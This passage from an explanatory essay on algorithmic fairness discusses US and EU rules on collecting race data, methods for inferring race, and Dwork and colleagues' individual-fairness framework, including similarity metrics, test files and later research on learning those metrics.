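An auditor can only use data that somebody has collected, and American rules on collection are inconsistent. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex. Lenders who offer car loans or credit cards generally may not, although the law also forbids them to discriminate. Bogen and colleagues trace the difference to two laws from the mid-1970s. Regulators applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act feared that lenders who asked about race would use the answers to discriminate. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act was originally meant to expose banks that took deposits from city neighborhoods but would not lend there, and Congress later expanded it to cover borrowers' race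 and sex.

In 1995 and 1998, the Federal Reserve considered letting other lenders collect the data voluntarily, but in 2003 it decided to keep the ban. Supporters of a change had pointed out that the feared abuse never appeared in mortgage lending. Lenders objected to the cost and said that questions about race might put off minority applicants. An exception lets lenders collect the data to test themselves for discrimination, and in most cases the government cannot demand the results.

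In 2013 federal agencies found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Because of the ban, nobody had a record of which borrowers those were. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to guess from surnames and addresses who should receive a share of the $80 million settlement, and some white borrowers got checks.

Many health insurers wrongly believed that collecting data on race was illegal. A 2003 Institute of Medicine report documenting racial gaps in care persuaded much of the industry to start collecting it. Insurers then found that most patients would not volunteer the information, perhaps because they feared how a company might use it.

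There is a very strong case that measuring discrimination requires sensitive data, but it is only plausible that measuring it leads to fairer treatment. Mortgage lending to minority communities rose after lenders began reporting race, and some gaps in health care narrowed after insurers began keeping records. However, Bogen and colleagues say they cannot show that the data caused either change.

Andrus and colleagues found that people trying to test for bias at technology companies usually had customers' age and gender but not their race. One person doing this work said that whenever his team presented an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?" One reason the data was missing was European privacy law, which does not forbid collecting data on race but makes it risky enough that many companies' lawyers prefer to avoid it. Dwork and Mulligan predicted something close to this, except that the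 obstacle was often caution about the law more than the law itself.

Companies also had reasons not to look for discrimination that had little to do with privacy. A company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Several interviewees described employers who thought it safer not to look. The essay leaves this out, which matters because relaxing privacy rules would not reduce the legal risk.

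An interviewee in finance gave the clearest support for the essay. He said that regulators don't enforce the ban on discrimination based on sexuality because they know lenders have no data on sexuality.

### Guessing people's race

An auditor who has no record of race can try to infer it, as the Bureau did for Ally's borrowers. The usual method in American finance uses a person's surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. It relies on census figures for how common the surname is in each group and for the neighborhood's racial makeup.

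The auditor's next step can change the answer. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points.

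Suppose the auditor assigns each person to whichever group is more likely. She then counts everyone in the rich neighborhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and finds approval rates of 100% and 0%. Her estimate of the gap is 100 points instead of 40.

Instead of a cut-off, she could use the probabilities as weights, counting each resident of the rich neighborhood as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. In this example she gets exactly 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbors alike. She would most want to catch a lender that treats neighbors differently because of their race. If that lender favored the advantaged group within each neighborhood, her method would spread those approvals across both groups and understate the gap.

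Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, guessing race from location alone. The cut-off exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, and the weights understated them. A stricter cut-off exaggerated the gaps even more. Requiring 90% confidence before assigning anyone to a group also meant leaving out 63% of applicants.

An auditor who has to guess applicants' race can still learn something, particularly if she reports both estimates. But a lender or a critic could choose whichever method supports their case. Chen and colleagues could measure the errors only because mortgage lenders have to record applicants' actual race.

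### The risks of collecting it

Collecting sensitive data still carries risks. The hiring experiment showed that some decision-makers discriminate when they have a sensitive fact about someone. The Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* lists further risks: companies may use the data in ways people never agreed to, force people into categories that don't fit, and build up surveillance in the name of fairness. The company that holds the data also gets to decide what counts as bias.

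The Partnership on AI adds that testing for bias can distract from whether a system should exist at all. Its example is software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the predictions are racially biased, and much less about whether a court should jail someone because of a statistical correlation. This is a good reason not to treat a passed bias test as permission to use a system, but a weaker reason to skip the test, since people can debate both questions and evidence of bias often starts the debate about whether to use the system at all.

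To lower the risks, Bogen and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data separately, labeling guesses as guesses, and making enforceable promises to use the data only against discrimination. A trusted outside body could also hold the data and share only the results with the company. That might reduce the distrust that Andrus and colleagues found, but a promise from a company that people already distrust would not be enough.

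### The law in late 2026

European law now accepts much of Dwork and Mulligan's argument, with many conditions. EU privacy law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process this data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

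The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", widened the exception. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The exception now covers companies and agencies that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them, along with the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Union justifies the change by calling bias detection "a substantial public interest" and mentions scoring tools for public permits, which could keep some groups from getting services.

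Anyone who uses Article 4a has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They may not give other parties access to it. Read literally, that last condition would stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor, who has the least reason to overlook a problem. Deletion could also make it harder to check later whether the bias has come back.

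Article 4a states explicitly that the wider exception does not oblige the newly included companies to look for bias. The exception would also matter little for the store's discount, because sex is not one of the special categories and a European store could record it under the ordinary privacy rules.

Disability groups were among the critics. In *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, the European Disability Forum objects that companies may now process health and disability data for this purpose without each person's consent, and warns that doing so on a large scale will come to seem normal. The worry is reasonable, but if consent were required and the people who most fear discrimination refused, the test would miss them. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities accepted a wider exception in January 2026, provided that the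 processing remained strictly necessary. The final text kept that standard.

The United States has moved the other way, by changing how the government responds to measured discrimination. In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. Trump had already revoked, in January 2025, the 1965 order under which federal contractors had to collect demographic data on job applicants.

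Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it, and workers can still sue over it without the government's help. To win, though, a worker has to show that a practice harms her group more than others, and she will usually need her employer's records to do that.

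## What did the authors propose instead, and how would it work?

In a few paragraphs near the end of the essay, Dwork and Mulligan ask readers to model each harm separately, since a tool that keeps information secret may do nothing about a biased loan offer. They also want big data treated as a sociotechnical system, which includes the software and the people, rules and institutions that shape and use it. They argue that people have to settle which values a system should serve before the mathematics can help, and that debating whether machines or people decide better misses the point. Software does have one advantage over a human brain, because programmers can build in a formally stated policy and test for it.

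The more practical proposals come from other fields. Dwork and Mulligan name them without explaining them, but it is fairly easy to see how most would apply to the store whose discount went almost entirely to men. A "standard offer" would presumably be one the store had to make to everybody. An inspector could use a test file, which is a set of constructed or chosen cases, to run the records of invented men and women through the program and compare the results. Required disclosures would reveal the program's categories, inputs and algorithm, including the line about men's shirts. Public participation would not apply to the store, because they suggest it only for systems that governments use. They offer no remedy for filter bubbles, which they call an open design problem.

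Dwork and Mulligan's most specific proposal is to let outsiders, such as policymakers, define which people a system must treat alike, and then to check the results with test files.

Dwork and Mulligan therefore propose disclosure, along with a right for people to see their own profiles, even though they criticize disclosure in the same essay. The two positions are consistent, because their complaint was that transparency alone cannot eliminate bias, and they call their own proposals incomplete too. An outside standard would also give the public something more useful to examine than an algorithm, which few people can read, because almost anyone can have an opinion on whether two loan applicants are alike.

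### A rule for treating similar people alike

The idea of an outside standard comes from *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), published in final form in 2012. The five computer scientists, who thank Mulligan in their acknowledgments, imagined that a regulator would impose the standard or a civil rights organization would propose it.

Their main example was Capital One, which used an advertising network to decide which credit cards to show new visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups with names such as "White Picket Fences". Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on the card company to be fair, so in their scheme the network does the sorting. The company can say what it wants, but the network has to obey one rule:

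D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

- x and y are any two people.
- d(x, y) is the similarity metric, a number that says how different the two are for this particular decision. Here it runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are as different as possible.
- M is the classifier. M(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome that x might get.
- D measures how far apart two such lists are. Take the difference in probability for each outcome, ignore the minus signs, add them up and halve the total. With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two people's chances of getting the better one.

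The rule, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, is this paper's version of individual fairness. It uses probabilities because a yes-or-no classifier needs a cutoff. If eleven applicants are in a row, each 0.1 away from the next, a lender using any cutoff between them will accept one person and reject a neighbor who is almost the same. With a lottery instead, the chance of acceptance can rise by ten percentage points at each step. The drawback is that two identical applicants may get different results by luck, which is fair under the rule.

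Many classifiers will satisfy the rule, so Dwork and colleagues choose among them based on the vendor's interests. The vendor, here the card company, assigns a loss L(x, a) to giving each person x each outcome a. A computer then finds each person's outcome probabilities, which must be at least zero and add up to one, that minimize the average expected loss while obeying the rule for every pair of people. This is a linear program, a kind of problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, and computers can solve it efficiently. It can still get very large, since the number of pairs grows from 499,500 for a thousand people to about 500 billion for a million.

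Suppose two applicants, Ana and Beth, are 0.1 apart, and a lender wants to show a better loan offer to Ana but not to Beth. It counts a loss of 1 if Ana misses the offer and a loss of 1 if Beth sees it. Without the rule, the lender can show the offer only to Ana and lose nothing. Under the rule, their chances of seeing it may differ by at most 0.1. If Ana's chance is p and Beth's is q, the total expected loss is (1 − p) + q, or 1 − (p − q), which is at least 0.9. Averaged over the two applicants, as in the paper, that is 0.45. Giving both the same chance would bring a total loss of 1, so the lender gains very little by trying to tell them apart.

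It can reach 0.9 by giving Ana a 100% chance and Beth 90%, or by giving Ana 10% and Beth 0%. Refusing everyone would also satisfy the rule. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism in *This Thing Called Fairness*, that treating similar people similarly doesn't show that the treatment is equitable or justified.

### Why equal rates are not enough

Statistical parity, or equal rates across groups, is easier to check, but it can be met regardless of which members of a group get the outcome. Mulligan and colleagues imagine a model that accepts 80% of men based on their characteristics and 80% of women at random. Dwork and colleagues describe a vendor that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failures will justify rejecting the group later. Carelessness can have a similar effect. They had heard of firms that interviewed enough minority candidates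 to pass an audit but took less care to invite the best ones.

Individual fairness produces parity by itself if the two groups are similar enough. Dwork and colleagues measure this similarity with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. They prove that, when no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest difference in the groups' rates that an individually fair classifier can produce. If someone could pair equal numbers of men and women so that partners were 0.05 apart on average, the rates for men and women could differ by at most five percentage points under any individually fair classifier.

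The rule gives no such protection when the groups are very different. Applied to 1,000 people, Dwork and colleagues' example has 100 in a minority and 900 in the majority. Ninety people in each group have low credit scores, and everyone else has a high score. Suppose the metric puts people with the same kind of score at distance 0, and a high scorer and a low scorer at distance 1. A lender can then show its good offer only to high scorers, who make up 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority. This satisfies the rule because people with the same kind of score are treated alike. A bigoted lender could even show low scorers a hostile message instead of a worse offer, which would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.

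For such cases they propose "fair affirmative action", which guarantees parity and keeps the similarity rule within each group but relaxes it between groups. The computer first matches members of the minority to members of the majority, spreading the matches evenly and keeping matched people as similar as possible. It then runs the linear program on the majority, including the vendor's losses on the matched minority members. Each minority member gets the same treatment as her match.

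In the example, the minority's ten high scorers match high scorers in the majority. Spreading the minority evenly means giving each of the other 90 an eight-in-nine chance of matching a high scorer too. If, within the majority, the lender still shows the good offer only to high scorers, 90% of each group will see it. But a low scorer in the minority now has an eight-in-nine chance of seeing the offer, while a low scorer in the majority has none.

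Whether this is fair depends on what the scores mean. Dwork and colleagues mention one philosophy behind affirmative action, that a metric can miss the potential of people who lacked the resources to develop it. On that view, the minority's strongest members really are similar to the majority's strongest, and the original metric was wrong. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork compared the approach to a Texas rule that guarantees the top students at each high school a place at a state university. Because the schools are segregated, the rule finds top performers in each group. Texas can do this without considering anyone's race, so a lender that matched people by race would be on weaker legal ground.

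### The link to differential privacy

The fairness rule generalizes differential privacy, a guarantee Dwork helped invent. Differential privacy applies the rule to two databases instead of two people. In this case, d is the number of records on which the databases differ, multiplied by a small number ε, and D compares probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference. With ε at 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

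This is a closer relationship than Dwork suggested at the FTC workshop, but the two definitions protect against different harms. Differential privacy limits what a stranger can learn about someone from a published result. The fairness rule limits how differently a decision-maker can treat two people, even if the decision-maker knows everything about them.

Dwork and colleagues also warn that statistical parity is a poor way to keep information secret. An advertiser could show an ad to people with HIV at the same rate as everyone else and still aim it at those among them who have AIDS.

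Differential privacy has a big practical advantage over fairness, because anyone can count the records on which two databases differ. Fairness requires someone to decide how alike two people are, which Dwork told Quanta Magazine was "a much harder problem".

### Checking a classifier from outside

A regulator could also use the rule to test a classifier that someone else had built. Dwork and colleagues credit the computer scientist Boaz Barak with the observation that the standard can depend on data the classifier never sees. Dwork and Mulligan do not spell out how a test file would do this, but the steps would be roughly these:

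1. The regulator uses whatever facts it thinks matter, including sensitive ones, to set the distance between pairs of people.
2. It runs both members of each pair through the classifier, supplying only the inputs that the classifier normally uses.
3. It checks whether the difference in their treatment is larger than the distance between them.

Suppose the regulator sets the distance between a man and a woman who spend the same amount at the store to 0. If the program always gives him the discount and never gives it to her, their treatment differs by 1, which is more than the distance between them, so the program fails. The regulator needs to know their sex to choose this pair, but the store does not.

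A failed test would be more informative than a passed one, because a single bad pair proves a violation, while a pass covers only the pairs tested. If the classifier decides by lottery, the tester also has to run each case many times, because one result can't reliably tell them whether the chance of a yes is 60% or 50%.

It also matters which output the regulator tests. In an experiment in *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) used data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of being arrested again. Shah moved a model's risk scores toward the middle, which shrank every gap between them to a tenth of its original size. The rate of violations fell from 22% to zero. But each defendant stayed on the same side of the 50% line, so a judge who used that line as a cutoff would have made the same decisions as before. The scores had also become almost useless as forecasts. A regulator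 that tested only the scores would have approved a system that treated defendants no more alike than the old one did.

### Who decides who is alike?

All of this requires a metric, and Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the assumption that one is available was one of the hardest parts of their framework. They thought a real one would probably be only "society's current best approximation to the truth". They pointed out that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and argued for making them public.

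Existing scores may carry the bias that the rule is supposed to prevent. According to Northeastern University's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, the metric would have to come from a fair system, which does not always exist.

No panel of experts could rate 500 billion pairs, but Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) showed in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that a small random sample of ratings can be enough for a weaker guarantee. For each of a large collection of overlapping comparisons between subgroups, their method keeps the average difference in treatment below the average distance plus a small tolerance. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the number of ratings needed.

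This method is better than comparing whole racial groups, which could let a lender favor unqualified people in one group over qualified people in another. But it can't guarantee anything for people whose subgroup is very small or hard for the program to identify.

Hardly anyone could say whether two applicants are 0.1 or 0.2 apart, so other researchers have looked for questions that experts can answer. Christina Ilvento, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), proposed asking a fair-minded "arbiter" mostly about which of two people a third person resembles more, which is easier to judge. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, considered an expert who can only accept or reject whole classifiers. Each classifier the expert accepts implies a crude metric, in which the distance between two people is 0 if they get the same decision and 1 if they don't.

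In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) returned to the three-person questions and allowed for mistakes in the answers. They proved that their method approaches the true metric as the data grow, if that metric is a certain kind of weighted distance between people's recorded features.

Their example is experts comparing chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. A true metric makes sense there because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. It makes less sense when two people disagree about whether a first-time burglar is similar to a repeat shoplifter. Neither has to be mistaken, so a method that treats their disagreement as noise would settle a moral question by averaging their answers.

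Shah's surveys give some idea of how much people disagree. Ten annotators for each group of defendants, black and white, judged whether 500 pairs were similar, using profiles that left out race. Their agreement was 0.55 for the black defendants and 0.51 for the white ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah then asked 30 black and 30 white respondents whether particular gaps in risk scores were acceptable for similar defendants. The black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and the white respondents 50%, but the study did not establish that the two populations have different limits.

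Letting each community set its own standard would not be enough either. Shah points out that if the rules cover only comparisons within a community, a system could follow them and still give everyone in one community the lowest score and everyone in another the highest.

People also want different kinds of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose measures for judging an AI system's outcomes, including both individual and group measures. Many wanted something more flexible than the standard options. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes earlier research in which experts relied on group measures because they were statistically feasible, while the people affected cared more about individual treatment. These findings are a good argument for the public participation that Dwork and Mulligan wanted, and for extending it beyond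 government systems.

Mulligan and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle what counts as fair. They argue that fairness has no single correct meaning, and that mathematical criteria work best as tests for particular kinds of unfairness. Their main case is also COMPAS. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Researchers later showed that the two standards cannot both be met when the groups' arrest rates differ as they did there. A similarity metric would probably not have ended the dispute, since each side could have asked for a different one.

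To bring such disagreements out earlier, Mulligan and colleagues offer a "Fairness Analytic", a set of tables with questions for the people designing or judging a system. The questions include what fairness is for, whose point of view counts and where the system ends. The answer to the last question can change whether people judge a tool like COMPAS to be fair. The researcher Angèle Christin found probation officers changing the information they entered until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. Running a test file through the software would not reveal this, which is a good reason to take the essay's discussion of sociotechnical systems seriously.

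That still leaves open who has the authority to choose a metric. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she didn't think humans could agree on who is similar to whom. Her answer was "sunshine," by which she meant publishing the metric so that people could argue about it and change it over time. At the FTC workshop she had said that the community must take responsibility for laying out such rules, and gave fair credit reporting as an area where it had done so. But American credit law is a weak precedent, because it names some facts that lenders may not hold against a borrower and mostly leaves them to decide how alike two borrowers are. A legislature that wrote a metric would have to make that decision itself and defend it to the people it disadvantaged.
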